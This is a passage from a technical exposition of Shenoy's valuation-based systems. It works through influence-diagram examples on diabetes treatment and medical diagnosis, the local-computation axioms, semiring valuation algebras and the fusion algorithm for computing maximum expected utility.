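| ¬*b* | ¬*g* | *t* | *d* | 0.00986 | 10 | 0.0986 |
| ¬*b* | ¬*g* | *t* | ¬*d* | 0.885654 | 5 | 4.42827 |
| ¬*b* | ¬*g* | ¬*t* | *d* | 0.00986 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬*b* | ¬*g* | ¬*t* | ¬*d* | 0.885654 | 10 | 8.85654 |

Each probability appears twice, once for each act, because treatment does not change how likely the patient is to have the disease or the symptoms.

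Next we sum out *D* by adding the rows in pairs, which leaves eight numbers, one for each combination of symptoms and act. We then maximise over *T* by keeping the larger number for each symptom pattern and recording the act that gives it.

| Symptoms | Treat | Do not treat | Maximum | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, *g* | 0.01287 | 0.00054 | 0.01287 | *t* |
| *b*, ¬*g* | 0.02813 | 0.05346 | 0.05346 | ¬*t* |
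| ¬*b*, *g* | 0.93213 | 0.08946 | 0.93213 | *t* |
| ¬*b*, ¬*g* | 4.52687 | 8.85654 | 8.85654 | ¬*t* |

Summing out *G* gives 0.06633 for patients with a blue toe and 9.78867 for patients without one. Summing out *B* gives 9.855, the maximum expected utility. The best strategy is to treat if and only if glucose is present.

Each number in the second table is the expected utility of an act for a patient with a given symptom pattern, multiplied by the probability of that pattern. For treating a patient with glucose and no blue toe, the expected utility is about 9.54 and the probability of the pattern is 0.097686, which gives 0.93213. Both acts in a row are multiplied by the same probability, so we can compare them without dividing it out. Demirer and Shenoy (2001), in *Sequential Valuation Networks for Asymmetric Decision Problems*, compare the sum and the maximum to "averaging out" and "folding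 back" in a decision tree. The tree uses probabilities that are conditional on the observations, so its averages are already expected utilities.

Whether the patient has a blue toe does not change the best act. Even with a blue toe, a patient with no glucose has only about a 2.6% chance of diabetes, far below the one third needed to justify treatment. The result is therefore 9.855, the same as in the decision tree with the glucose test alone. The glucose test raises expected utility by 0.855, compared with 1 for a perfect test.

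### A misprint in the published solution

Shenoy's 1991 paper gives the maximum expected utility as 9.864, which is 0.009 too high. The last row of the joint table swaps two digits, giving 0.885654 × 10 as 8.86554 instead of 8.85654, and the error carries through every later step to the total.

We can check the corrected figure without the table. Under the best strategy, the intern treats the 9% of patients who have both diabetes and glucose, for a utility of 10 each, which contributes 0.9. The 0.9% who have glucose without diabetes also get treatment, at a utility of 5, and contribute 0.045. The 89.1% with neither go untreated at a utility of 10 and contribute 8.91. The remaining 1% have diabetes without glucose, go untreated, and contribute nothing. The total is

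0.9 + 0.045 + 8.91 = 9.855.

The error does not change the strategy, since not treating is better in that row with either number. But anyone who compared 9.864 with the value of the glucose test alone would wrongly conclude that looking at the toe was worth 0.009. The same tables print 0.08646 instead of 0.08946 as the value of not treating a patient with glucose and no blue toe. This does not affect the total, because treating has the higher value in that row and maximisation keeps only that value.

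### Recording the optimal strategy

The maximum alone does not say what to do, so each time we maximise over a decision, we must also save the acts that achieved the maximum. Shenoy calls the saved table a solution for the decision. Formally, if π is a utility valuation on *h*, a solution for *A* is a function Ψ from the frame of *h* − {*A*} to the frame of *A* such that

π↓(*h* − {*A*})(*c*) = π(*c*, Ψ(*c*))

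for every configuration *c*. In the diabetes problem, Ψ is the last column of the table of symptom patterns. If two acts tie, either will do, so a problem can have several solutions with the same expected utility.

Choosing the best act row by row also gives the best of all 16 strategies. The expected utility of any strategy is the sum of four numbers from that table, one from each row. Always treating, for instance, gives 0.01287 + 0.02813 + 0.93213 + 4.52687 = 5.5. The choice in one row does not restrict the choice in another, so taking the larger number in every row gives the largest sum. This takes four comparisons, without having to compare all 16 strategies. With five symptoms, it would take 32 comparisons, while the number of strategies would be about 4.3 billion.

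A problem with several decisions takes one more step. Suppose that after choosing the treatment, the intern also chooses a high or low dose, *Q*, knowing the same symptoms. If we remove *Q* before *T*, its solution gives the best dose for each of the eight configurations of *B*, *G* and *T*, including those with treatments the intern will never give. A strategy must specify the dose from the symptoms alone. To obtain it, we read the saved tables forwards in time. We look up the treatment for the observed symptoms, then the dose for those symptoms and that treatment.

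## The axioms that make local computation correct

Local computation is useful only if it gives the same answer as computing with the full table. *Axioms for Probability and Belief-Function Propagation* (Shenoy and Shafer, 1990) gives three conditions on combination and marginalisation that guarantee this. Yager and Liu (2007) reprinted the paper in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*.

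### The three axioms

Let α be a valuation on *g*, let β be a valuation on *h*, and let γ be any other valuation.

1. Combination axiom: the order and grouping of combinations do not matter. In symbols, α ⊗ β = β ⊗ α and α ⊗ (β ⊗ γ) = (α ⊗ β) ⊗ γ.
2. Order axiom: the order in which we remove variables does not matter. If *k* ⊆ *f* ⊆ *g*, then (α↓*f*)↓*k* = α↓*k*.
3. Distributive axiom: we can remove a variable from the valuations that mention it and leave the others alone. In symbols, (α ⊗ β)↓*g* = α ⊗ β↓(*g* ∩ *h*).

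Shenoy and Shafer call the distributive axiom the crucial one. We calculate its left side by building a table on *g* ∪ *h* and then removing the variables that appear only in β. On the right side, we remove those variables from β first, so we never build that table.

Shenoy (2025), in *Graphical Models for Belief Functions*, states the distributive axiom for one variable at a time. If *R* belongs to *h* but not to *g*, then

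(α ⊗ β)↓((*g* ∪ *h*) − {*R*}) = α ⊗ β↓(*h* − {*R*}).

Repeating this for every variable in *h* but not in *g* gives the 1990 version. The reverse derivation requires vacuous valuations. We combine α with a table of ones on all the variables except *R*. This changes none of α's values, and we then apply the 1990 version to the wider table.

### Proof for sums and products

For probabilities, the combination axiom holds because multiplication is commutative and associative, and the order axiom holds because removing variables in stages adds up the same entries as removing them all at once.

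For the distributive axiom, let *c* be a configuration of all the variables except *R*. Then

Σ*ᵣ* α(*c*↓*g*) × β(*c*↓(*h* − {*R*}), *r*) = α(*c*↓*g*) × Σ*ᵣ* β(*c*↓(*h* − {*R*}), *r*).

*R* is not in the domain of α, so the factor α(*c*↓*g*) is the same for every *r*, and we can take it outside the sum by the distributive law, *ab* + *ac* = *a*(*b* + *c*).

In the diabetes problem, suppose we want to remove glucose from the combination of ρ ⊗ μ, which is on {*B*, *D*}, and ν, which is on {*G*, *D*}. At (*b*, *d*) the two sides are

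0.0014 × 0.9 + 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.0014 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.0014.

The proofs involve no conditional probabilities and no division, a point that Shafer and Shenoy (1990) stress in *Probability Propagation*.

The proofs also work for negative numbers. *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation* (Shenoy and Shafer, 2013), a shorter 1988 version of the axioms, nevertheless requires the entries of a probability valuation to be non-negative and not all zero. The requirement concerns contradictions. If one table rules out diabetes and another rules out its absence, their product is zero everywhere, and Shenoy and Shafer treat the two as impossible to combine. If negative entries were allowed, a table containing 1 and −1 would also sum to zero, even though there is no contradiction.

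### From the axioms to small tables

Shenoy and Shafer apply the distributive axiom to a collection of domains by deleting one domain at a time. We can delete a domain if one other domain contains every variable that it shares with the rest. We marginalise its valuation to the shared variables, combine the result with the valuation on that other domain, and leave the other valuations unchanged. A collection that we can reduce to a single domain this way is called a hypertree.

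The ring of four colleagues is not a hypertree. The domain {*W*, *X*} shares *W* with one neighbouring domain and *X* with another, and no other domain contains both. The same pattern holds for the other three domains, so there is no domain we can delete first. We can fix this by merging the four pairs into {*W*, *X*, *Y*} and {*W*, *Y*, *Z*}. We can then delete the first set by summing out *X*, which leaves a table on {*W*, *Y*} with the value 1 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.25 where *W* and *Y* agree and 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1 where they disagree.

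Summing *Z* out of the other two tables gives 10/41 for agreement and 8/41 for disagreement. There are two configurations of each kind, so *W* and *Y* agree with probability 2 × 1.25 × 10/41 = 25/41 and disagree with probability 2 × 1 × 8/41 = 16/41. The largest table had eight entries, while the joint table has 16.

To find the marginals for every domain at once, we link the domains in a tree and do such calculations in both directions along each link. A decision problem needs only the marginal for the empty set, so one direction is enough. Other schemes for finding all the marginals require more than the three axioms. Lauritzen and Jensen (1997), in *Local computation with valuations from a commutative semigroup*, worked out the extra assumptions for two of these schemes and showed that both can handle belief functions.

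### Other operations that satisfy the axioms

The proof for sums and products used only the facts that addition and multiplication are commutative and associative and that multiplication distributes over addition. Other pairs of operations have the same properties.

| Subject | Combine by | Remove a variable by | Distributive law | Vacuous value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Multiplication | Sum | *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *ac* | 1 |
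| Dynamic programming, rewards | Addition | Maximum | *a* + max(*b*, *c*) = max(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*) | 0 |
| Dynamic programming, costs | Addition | Minimum | *a* + min(*b*, *c*) = min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*) | 0 |
| Possibility theory | Minimum | Maximum | min(*a*, max(*b*, *c*)) = max(min(*a*, *b*), min(*a*, *c*)) | 1 |
| Constraints, propositional logic | "And" | "Or" | *a* and (*b* or *c*) = (*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*) | True |

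Belief functions satisfy the axioms too, although they attach their weights to sets of configurations and so do not fit into the table.

Shenoy (2013), in *Valuation-Based Systems for Discrete Optimization*, a paper from 1990, works through a cost problem taken from Bertelè and Brioschi's book. There are five variables with two values each, and the total cost is

*F*₁(*A*, *C*, *E*) + *F*₂(*A*, *B*) + *F*₃(*B*, *D*, *E*).

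Only *F*₁ mentions *C*, so we can remove *C* from *F*₁ alone. At (*a*, *e*), for instance, *F*₁ is 1 with *c* and 5 with ¬*c*, and we keep the 1. In the same way, we can remove *D* from *F*₃ alone. The results are:

| Smaller table | *e* | ¬*e* |
|---|---|---|
| *F*₁ without *C*, at *a* | 1 | 3 |
| *F*₁ without *C*, at ¬*a* | 2 | 4 |
| *F*₃ without *D*, at *b* | 0 | 3 |
| *F*₃ without *D*, at ¬*b* | 4 | 1 |

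Next we add these tables together and remove *E*. At (*a*, *b*) the cost is 1 + 0 with *e* and 3 + 3 with ¬*e*, so we keep 1. Adding *F*₂ completes the calculation:

| | (*a*, *b*) | (*a*, ¬*b*) | (¬*a*, *b*) | (¬*a*, ¬*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After removing *E* | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *F*₂ | 4 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The minimum cost is 2. Reading the choices back gives ¬*a*, *b*, *e* and *d*, with either value of *C*. The local computation used no table with more than eight entries, while the joint table has 32. Shenoy notes that this method is nonserial dynamic programming, and that the local algorithms for probability are also dynamic programming in an abstract sense.

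In propositional logic, a valuation is the truth table of a formula. The combination of "*p* or *q*" and "not *q*" is true only when *p* is true and *q* is false. To remove *q*, we check whether some value of *q* makes the combination true. Such a value exists exactly when *p* is true, so we have deduced *p*. If we remove every variable, the single value left is "true" when the formulas are consistent and "false" when they contradict each other. Constraints work the same way, with "true" marking the acceptable configurations.

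Some natural choices of operations violate the axioms. We cannot use addition both to combine tables and to remove variables, because 1 + (2 + 3) is 6 while (1 + 2) + (1 + 3) is 7. This is one reason additive utilities are awkward. Averaging the opinions of several experts violates the combination axiom because the result depends on how the opinions are grouped. Averaging 0 with 0, then averaging the result with 1, gives 0.5, whereas averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 1 gives 0.25.

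### Pulcinella

The 1991 paper *PULCINELLA* (Saffiotti and Umkehrer, 2013) describes a Lisp program that exploits this generality. Pulcinella can calculate with probabilities, belief functions, true-or-false values or possibilities. The user defines the variables and their relations once, and can then try the same model under each theory by entering suitable numbers. To add a theory, the user must prove that it satisfies the axioms and then write six functions: combination, marginalisation, two that supply default valuations, one that normalises the results, and one for any final adjustments.

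In one of their examples, Francesco will wear a black, white or polka-dot suit. His washing machine is broken, which is 80% evidence against white. He has also said he dislikes clothes of a single colour, which is 90% evidence against both black and white. If we simplify the example, each piece of evidence is a valuation on one variable, and we can combine the two by taking their minimum, as in possibility theory, or by multiplying them.

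| | Black | White | Polka-dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken washing machine | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Dislike of a single colour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Combined by minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Combined by multiplication | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |

Taking the minimum leaves black and white equally possible, even though there is more evidence against white. Multiplication gives white only a fifth of the weight of black. Both rules satisfy the axioms, so the choice between them must depend on what the numbers mean.

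### Testing the axioms on decision problems

Decision problems need a separate check of the axioms because they have two ways of removing a variable. The combination axiom still holds as long as all combination is by multiplication.

The order axiom fails, as the results of 10 and 9 for ρ ⊗ π showed, but Shenoy's rule of following the precedence constraints repairs it. In the axiom, this means that if *f* or *k* contains a variable, it must also contain every variable that comes before it. Of the 16 subsets of the four variables in the diabetes problem, six qualify: ∅, {*B*}, {*G*}, {*B*, *G*}, {*B*, *G*, *T*} and the full set. The set {*D*} does not qualify because *B*, *G* and *T* all come before *D*. Given perfect recall, the order axiom holds for the qualifying sets because any two permitted orders differ only by swaps that don't change the result.

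We can test the distributive axiom in its one-variable form, where only one of the two ways of removing a variable is involved. For a random variable we take a sum, and the earlier proof applies unchanged. For a decision variable *A*, we need

max*ₐ* (*u* × β(*a*)) = *u* × max*ₐ* β(*a*),

where *u* is the value of the outside factor and we hold the other variables fixed. If *u* is positive, multiplying by it preserves the ranking of the acts, so the equation holds. If *u* is zero, both sides are zero. But a negative *u* reverses the ranking. Suppose *u* = −1 and the two acts have the values 2 and 5. The left side is max(−2, −5) = −2, and the right side is −1 × 5 = −5.

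The distributive axiom therefore holds for maximisation only if the outside factor is never negative. The optimisation problems in the table don't need this condition, because adding a negative number to every option leaves their ranking unchanged. Shenoy describes the fusion algorithm as a hybrid of the local methods for probability and for optimisation. Probability pairs multiplication with sums, and dynamic programming pairs addition with maxima or minima. The hybrid also has to pair multiplication with maxima, which is why it needs the extra condition.

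Probability valuations always meet the condition. So does the diabetes problem, in which the only utility valuation already mentions the only decision.

### Utility functions with negative factors

When the utility function is a product, Shenoy's method multiplies the utility valuations and otherwise goes on as before. This is safe if none of them has a negative value, but a common type of utility function for cautious investors does have a negative factor. Suppose the investor's utility is always below zero, and each extra unit of money halves its distance from zero. If one decision brings in *x* units and another brings in *y*, the utility is

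−(1/2)^(*x* + *y*) = −1 × (1/2)^*x* × (1/2)^*y*.

Let the choices be 0 or 2 units for *x* and 0 or 1 unit for *y*. The investor should take all three units, for a utility of −1/8. But if we leave the −1 outside and maximise the other two factors separately, each reaches its largest value, 1, when the investor takes no money. Multiplying by −1 then gives −1, which is the worst of the four possible results.

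Attaching the −1 to one of the factors doesn't help, because that factor would then be a negative outside factor when we maximised the other. Adding a constant to make every utility positive would leave the investor's preferences unchanged, but the resulting utility, 1 − (1/2)^(*x* + *y*), can't be written as a function of *x* times a function of *y*.

We can instead drop the −1 and minimise. We can take a non-negative factor outside a minimum, just as we can with a maximum, so the separate calculations give 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Restoring the sign gives the correct utility, −1/8. This works because the sign is the same everywhere. If a utility factor is positive for some configurations and negative for others, one safe option is to combine it with the valuations that mention the decision before maximising, though this makes the table larger.

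### Valuation algebras

Jürg Kohlas developed a general theory of the axioms in his 2003 book *Information Algebras*. A valuation algebra is a set of valuations, each with a domain, together with combination and marginalisation. Guan (2026) lists its axioms in *On the Relationship Between Semiring-Induced Valuation Algebra Isomorphisms and Semiring Isomorphisms*. They include Shenoy and Shafer's three axioms and rules for keeping track of domains. They also require that every set of variables has a vacuous valuation, and that any two vacuous valuations combine into the vacuous valuation on the union of their domains.

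An optional axiom, stability, requires that removing a variable from a vacuous valuation leaves a vacuous valuation. It doesn't hold for probability, where summing *B* out of a table of ones gives 1 + 1 = 2, but it does hold for dynamic programming, where max(0, 0) = 0.

An information algebra also requires that combining a valuation with a marginal of itself changes nothing. Constraints have this property because restating part of a constraint rules out nothing new. Relational databases, where combination joins two tables and marginalisation drops columns, have it too. Probability does not, which is why adding a table that repeated known information made the diabetes factors ill-defined.

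Kohlas and Nic Wilson showed in 2008 how to build a valuation algebra from a much simpler object, a semiring. A semiring is a set of values with two commutative and associative operations, + and ×, where × distributes over +. In Guan's version it also has a zero and a one that behave in the usual way. If we combine tables of semiring values with × and remove variables with +, the tables form a valuation algebra. The proof has the same main steps as the one for ordinary sums and products. An analyst with a new way of measuring uncertainty can therefore check a few laws about single values instead of three axioms about functions of many variables.

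Every row of the table of operations gives a semiring if we add minus infinity as the "zero" for rewards and plus infinity for costs. In semiring terms, the sign problem in decision problems is that the non-negative numbers form a semiring under maximum and multiplication, but the real numbers do not. Even with non-negative utilities, a decision problem does not fit into a single semiring, because solving it removes some variables by summing and others by maximising.

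### Recent results

Researchers have recently applied valuation algebras to other fields. Guan cites Athanasios Evangelou-Oost's 2025 University of Queensland thesis, *Concurrent Valuation Algebras*, as part of the work on distributed systems, in which several computers or programs run at once. Guan's own August 2026 paper is about when two semirings produce essentially the same valuation algebra.

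The paper makes this precise through isomorphisms, which are one-to-one translations that preserve the operations, so translating and then calculating gives the same result as calculating and then translating. Guan first proves that if two semirings are isomorphic, so are their valuation algebras, with the translation applied to every entry of every table. For example, logarithms turn multiplication into addition and preserve the ranking of numbers, so they translate the semiring of non-negative numbers with multiplication and maximum into the semiring used in dynamic programming with rewards. Searching for the most probable configuration is therefore the same calculation as searching for the largest total reward.

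The converse is harder, and Guan proves it under two conditions. First, adding a value to itself must leave it unchanged, as when addition means taking a maximum. Second, a non-zero value that equals its own square must not give zero when multiplied by another non-zero value. Sets with union as addition and intersection as multiplication violate the second condition, because {1} ∩ {1} = {1} but {1} ∩ {2} is empty.

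The proof starts from valuations on the empty set. Each is a single value, so an isomorphism of the valuation algebras matches the values of one semiring with those of the other. Since the isomorphism preserves combination, this matching preserves multiplication. For addition, Guan considers tables that have a one at a single configuration and zeros elsewhere. The isomorphism must send each of these to a table of the same kind, so apart from renaming configurations, it translates every table entry by entry. Removing the variable from a one-variable table with entries *a* and *b* and zeros elsewhere gives *a* + *b*. The isomorphism preserves marginalisation, so the translation of *a* + *b* is the sum of the translations of *a* and *b*.

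Possibility theory and dynamic programming both meet Guan's conditions, so we can use the converse to compare them. In possibility theory, combining any value with itself leaves it unchanged, because min(*a*, *a*) = *a*. In dynamic programming with rewards, this is true only of 0 and minus infinity. The two semirings are therefore not isomorphic, and by Guan's theorem neither are their valuation algebras. This means no translation like the logarithm can turn one calculation into the other. The theorem does not apply to ordinary probability, where adding a non-zero value to itself doubles it.

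## The fusion algorithm

The fusion algorithm removes the variables of a decision problem one at a time, each time combining only the valuations that involve that variable. Shenoy (1997), in *Binary Join Trees for Computing Marginals in the Shenoy-Shafer Architecture*, traces the procedure to genetics, where Chris Cannings, Elizabeth Thompson and Mark Skolnick used it in 1978 to calculate probabilities on family trees and called it "peeling".

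### Fusion with respect to one variable

Take a collection of valuations α₁, …, αₖ with domains *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ. To fuse the collection with respect to a variable *X*, we combine all the valuations that have *X* in their domain, remove *X* from the result, and leave the other valuations alone. In symbols,

Fus*ₓ*{α₁, …, αₖ} = {α↓(*h* − {*X*})} ∪ {α*ᵢ* | *X* ∉ *h*ᵢ},

where α is the combination of the valuations that mention *X*, and *h* is the union of their domains.

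Fusion can find how common a blue toe is among the intern's patients without building a table that includes both symptoms. We start with ρ on {*D*}, μ on {*B*, *D*} and ν on {*G*, *D*}. Only ν involves glucose, so fusing with respect to *G* replaces ν with a table of ones on {*D*} and changes nothing else. Fusing with respect to *D* then combines the three tables into one on {*B*, *D*} and sums out *D*, which leaves 0.0068 for a blue toe, as before.

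### The algorithm

For a decision problem, the steps are:

1. Choose a variable that comes before none of the other remaining variables.
2. Combine all the valuations that mention it.
3. Marginalise it out of the result. If it is a decision variable, save the best acts.
4. Put the result back into the collection in place of the valuations combined in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until no variables remain, then multiply together any numbers left in the collection. The product is the maximum expected utility.
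6. Read the saved tables forwards in time to obtain an optimal strategy.

The multiplication in step 5 is usually unnecessary. Shenoy stated the theorem in 1991 as if the last fusion always left a single number, which is true when the valuation network is connected. But if we added a variable for tomorrow's weather to the diabetes problem, with a probability table for that variable alone and no other valuation that includes it, fusion would end with two numbers, 9.855 for the patient and 1 for the weather. Shenoy's later version of the theorem allows for this by combining whatever is left.

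### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, if we fuse out all the variables of a well-defined decision problem in an order that respects the precedence constraints, we get the same number as if we built the joint valuation and marginalised it to the empty set. The 1991 paper refers readers to a working paper for the proof. Shenoy's 1996 chapter *Axioms for Dynamic Programming* proves the theorem for optimisation problems, where the same operation removes every variable and any order works. The same argument works for decision problems if we remove the variables in a permitted order.

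For a single fusion, let α, with domain *h*, be the combination of the valuations whose domains include *X*, and let β, with domain *g*, be the combination of the rest.

- By the combination axiom, we can group the valuations this way, so the combination of the whole collection is β ⊗ α.
- By the distributive axiom, removing *X* from β ⊗ α gives β ⊗ α↓(*h* − {*X*}), because *X* is not in *g*.
- By the definition of fusion, the fused collection consists of α↓(*h* − {*X*}) and the valuations that make up β. Its combination is therefore β ⊗ α↓(*h* − {*X*}).

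So combining all the valuations and then removing *X* gives the same valuation as fusing with respect to *X* and then combining the results. If every valuation mentions *X*, there is no β and the two calculations are identical.

We finish the proof by induction. Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ be a permitted order, and let *C*ⱼ be the collection after the first *j* fusions. We claim that the combination of *C*ⱼ equals the joint valuation with *X*₁, …, *X*ⱼ removed in that order. For *j* = 0 this is the definition of the joint valuation. If the claim holds for *j*, applying the single-fusion result to *C*ⱼ and the next variable proves it for *j* + 1. After *n* fusions no variables remain, so the combination of *C*ₙ is the joint valuation with every variable removed. By the order axiom, restricted to permitted orders, this number is the same for every permitted order.

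When *X* is a decision variable, the distributive axiom requires β to have no negative values. Shenoy ensures this by assuming that the problem has a single utility valuation whose domain includes every decision. Each fusion removes only one variable, so this domain still includes every remaining decision. Whenever we maximise, the utility valuation is therefore part of α, and β is a product of probability valuations. If a utility table omits a decision, such as whether to order a free test, an analyst can meet the assumption by repeating the table for each option in that decision.

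The 1996 chapter relates this condition to older work on dynamic programming. In 1964, L. G. Mitten required combination to be monotonic, meaning that raising one of the two values combined never lowers the result. Shenoy proves that monotonicity implies the distributive axiom when marginalisation is a maximum. The converse also holds, because if *v* is at least as large as *w*, the axiom makes *u* combined with *v* at least as large as *u* combined with *w*. Multiplication is monotonic in the second factor exactly when the first factor is not negative. Mitten also required the objective function to break up into a series of stages, which fusion doesn't need. Shenoy suggests taking the fusion algorithm as the general definition of dynamic programming, and the three axioms as conditions under which it works.

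### A medical diagnosis problem

Shenoy's other medical example has a chain from a disease (*D*) through a pathological state (*P*) to a symptom (*S*). The physician sees only the symptom before choosing whether to treat (*T*). The numbers below come from Shenoy (2009).

Ten percent of patients have the disease. The pathological state occurs in 80% of those with the disease and 15% of those without it. The symptom occurs in 70% of patients with the pathological state and 20% of those without it. The four valuations are ρ on {*D*}, ν on {*P*, *D*}, μ on {*S*, *P*}, and the utilities π on {*T*, *P*, *D*}. The constraints are *S* → *T*, *T* → *P* and *T* → *D*. The next table shows the utilities, with the product of ρ and ν in the first row.

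| | *p*, *d* | *p*, ¬*d* | ¬*p*, *d* | ¬*p*, ¬*d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.08 | 0.135 | 0.02 | 0.765 |
| Utility of treating | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Utility of not treating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

We remove *D* first. Three valuations mention it, ρ, ν and π, and together they cover *T*, *P* and *D*. For a treated patient with the pathological state, the sum is 0.08 × 10 + 0.135 × 6 = 1.61. The other three entries follow in the same way:

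| After removing *D* | *p* | ¬*p* |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| ¬*t* | 0.27 | 7.67 |

The collection now contains this table and μ. Both mention *P*, so we combine them and sum out *P*. For a treated patient with the symptom, this gives 0.7 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 3.22 = 1.771. The full result is:

| After removing *P* | Treat | Do not treat | Maximum | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 1.771 | 1.723 | 1.771 | *t* |
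| ¬*s* | 3.059 | 6.217 | 6.217 | ¬*t* |

Removing *T* keeps the larger number in each row, and removing *S* adds these two numbers. The maximum expected utility is 1.771 + 6.217 = 7.988, and the physician should treat only patients with the symptom.

The tables stay small throughout:

| Variable removed | Variables in the combined table | Rows | Collection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | *T*, *P*, *D* | 8 | A table on {*T*, *P*}, and μ |
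| *P* | *S*, *T*, *P* | 8 | A table on {*S*, *T*} |
| *T* | *S*, *T* | 4 | A table on {*S*} |
| *S* | *S* | 2 | The number 7.988 |

The joint table would have 16 rows. We avoid it because the symptom's table stays out of the calculation until *D* has gone.

The decision to treat is close. The symptom has probability 0.3075, and dividing the first row by this probability gives expected utilities of about 5.76 for treating and 5.60 for not treating. A patient with the symptom has a 48.9% chance of having the pathological state, and treatment is worthwhile when that chance is above about 47.6%. A physician who treated nobody would have an expected utility of 1.723 + 6.217 = 7.94, so seeing the symptom is worth only 0.048.

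### What the saved tables depend on

We choose the saved acts for a decision using only α, but they are also best in the joint valuation because the factors outside α are never negative.

A saved table can therefore be much smaller than the list of everything the decision maker knows. Suppose a new test reveals the pathological state, so that the physician sees both *P* and *S* before choosing. We must now remove *D* first and then *T*. After we remove *D*, the only valuation that includes *T* is the table on {*T*, *P*} above. Maximising over *T* gives 1.61 for patients with the pathological state, who should get treatment, and 7.67 for the others, who should not. The saved table has two rows and doesn't include the symptom.

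Fusion shows that the symptom is irrelevant once the physician knows the pathological state. The strategy is still defined for all four combinations of *P* and *S*, but it gives the same act whatever the value of *S*. Its expected utility is 1.61 + 7.67 = 9.28, so the test is worth up to 1.292 more than the symptom alone.

### Choosing the order

The constraints in the original problem also permit the order *P*, *D*, *T*, *S*. The valuations that involve *P* are ν, μ and π. Together they cover all four variables, so removing *P* first requires a table with 16 rows. This is as large as the full joint table, even though ρ is not yet included.

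For a treated patient with the symptom, removing *P* leaves 5.92 if the patient has the disease and 1.31 if not. Multiplying by ρ and adding gives 0.1 × 5.92 + 0.9 × 1.31 = 1.771, the same answer as before.

The amount of computation needed to remove a variable depends on its neighbours, the variables that share a valuation with it. Fusion builds one table over the variable and all its neighbours, then reduces it to a table over the neighbours alone. Initially *D* has two neighbours, *P* and *T*, while *P* has three. Removing a variable can also create new neighbours. If we remove *P* first, *S* becomes a neighbour of *D*, although no original valuation includes both.

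A common rule for choosing the order is one-step-look-ahead, which Shenoy credits to Scott Olmsted and Augustine Kong. At each step, we consider the variables that the constraints allow us to remove next and remove the one that requires the smallest combined table, breaking ties arbitrarily. In the medical problem, removing *D* requires a table of 8 rows and removing *P* requires 16, so we remove *D* before *P*. A variable that appears in only one valuation is a good candidate, since removing it requires no combination.

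In the five-variable cost problem from Bertelè and Brioschi's book, the rule therefore starts with *C* or *D*. Starting with *E* would combine two tables that together cover all five variables, producing a table with 32 rows. After *C* and *D* are removed, removing the other three variables takes the same amount of computation in any order.

The rule is based only on the next step, so it can lead to a choice that takes little computation now but a lot later. This happens in the ring of four colleagues if they have different numbers of possible views. Let *W* have 2, *X* and *Z* have 5 each, and *Y* have 10, with a table for each neighbouring pair as before.

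| First removal | Rows needed | Rows needed for the next removal |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 | 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 |
| *X* | 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 | 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 |

One-step-look-ahead removes *W* first, because this needs a table of 50 rows, the smallest of any first step. But *X*, *Y* and *Z* then all share tables with one another, and removing any of them next takes a table of 250 rows. Starting with *X* requires a larger first table, but no table in that order exceeds 100 rows.

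No known method always finds the best order efficiently. Stefan Arnborg, Derek Corneil and Andrzej Proskurowski proved in 1987 that the problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case in time polynomial in the number of variables would yield polynomial-time methods for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which researchers have found none in decades. Precedence constraints can make the choice easier by ruling out orders, as in the medical problem, where only two are left. But the choice can still be hard when a problem has a large group of random variables with no constraints among them.

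A poor order takes more time and memory but doesn't change the answer, so an analyst can safely use a rule of thumb. A different architecture can sometimes be more efficient than even the best permitted order. *From influence diagrams to multi-operator cluster DAGs* describes one that uses the mixture of operations in an influence diagram to reduce the constrained induced width, with potentially exponential savings.

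### A chain of thirty variables

Fusion saves far more in a long chain. Suppose a sender transmits a 0 or a 1, each with probability 1/2, and the signal passes through 29 relays. Each relay passes on the digit it received with probability 0.95 and flips it otherwise. The receiver sees only the last relay's output and guesses which digit the sender transmitted. A correct guess has utility 1 and a wrong guess has utility 0.

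Let *X*₁ be the sender's digit, *X*₂ to *X*₃₀ the relays' outputs, and *A* the guess. The utility table is on {*A*, *X*₁}, and the observation is *X*₃₀, at the opposite end of the chain from *X*₁. The joint table for the 30 random variables and one decision has 2³¹ rows, more than two billion.

We start by removing *X*₁. The valuations that mention it are its own probabilities, the table for the first relay and the utilities, and they cover only *A*, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The result is a table on {*A*, *X*₂}, with 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 where the guess matches *X*₂ and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 where it doesn't. Removing *X*₂ gives a table on {*A*, *X*₃} with the entries

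0.95 × 0.475 + 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.4525 for a match, and

0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.475 = 0.0475 otherwise.

Each further step has the same form. After we remove *X*₂₉, the entries are about 0.2618 and 0.2382. The best guess is still the digit that arrives. Adding 0.2618 for each of the two possible digits gives an expected utility of 0.5236, barely better than tossing a coin.

Each of the 29 removals uses a table of eight rows. Removing *A* then uses a table of four rows and removing *X*₃₀ uses one of two, so the total is 29 × 8 + 4 + 2 = 238 rows. An extra relay would add eight rows but would double the size of the joint table.

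In this problem we don't need to choose the order carefully, because all the permitted orders require 238 rows. *A* is at one end of the line and *X*₃₀ is at the other, so each of the 29 variables between them has exactly two neighbours when we remove it.

If the receiver could see the outputs of all 29 relays, there would be 2²⁹ possible observations, or about 537 million. But after removing *X*₁, only the table on {*A*, *X*₂} would mention *A*, so the saved table would again have two rows. The receiver should guess whatever the first relay sent and ignore the other 28.

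### Join trees and repeated calculations

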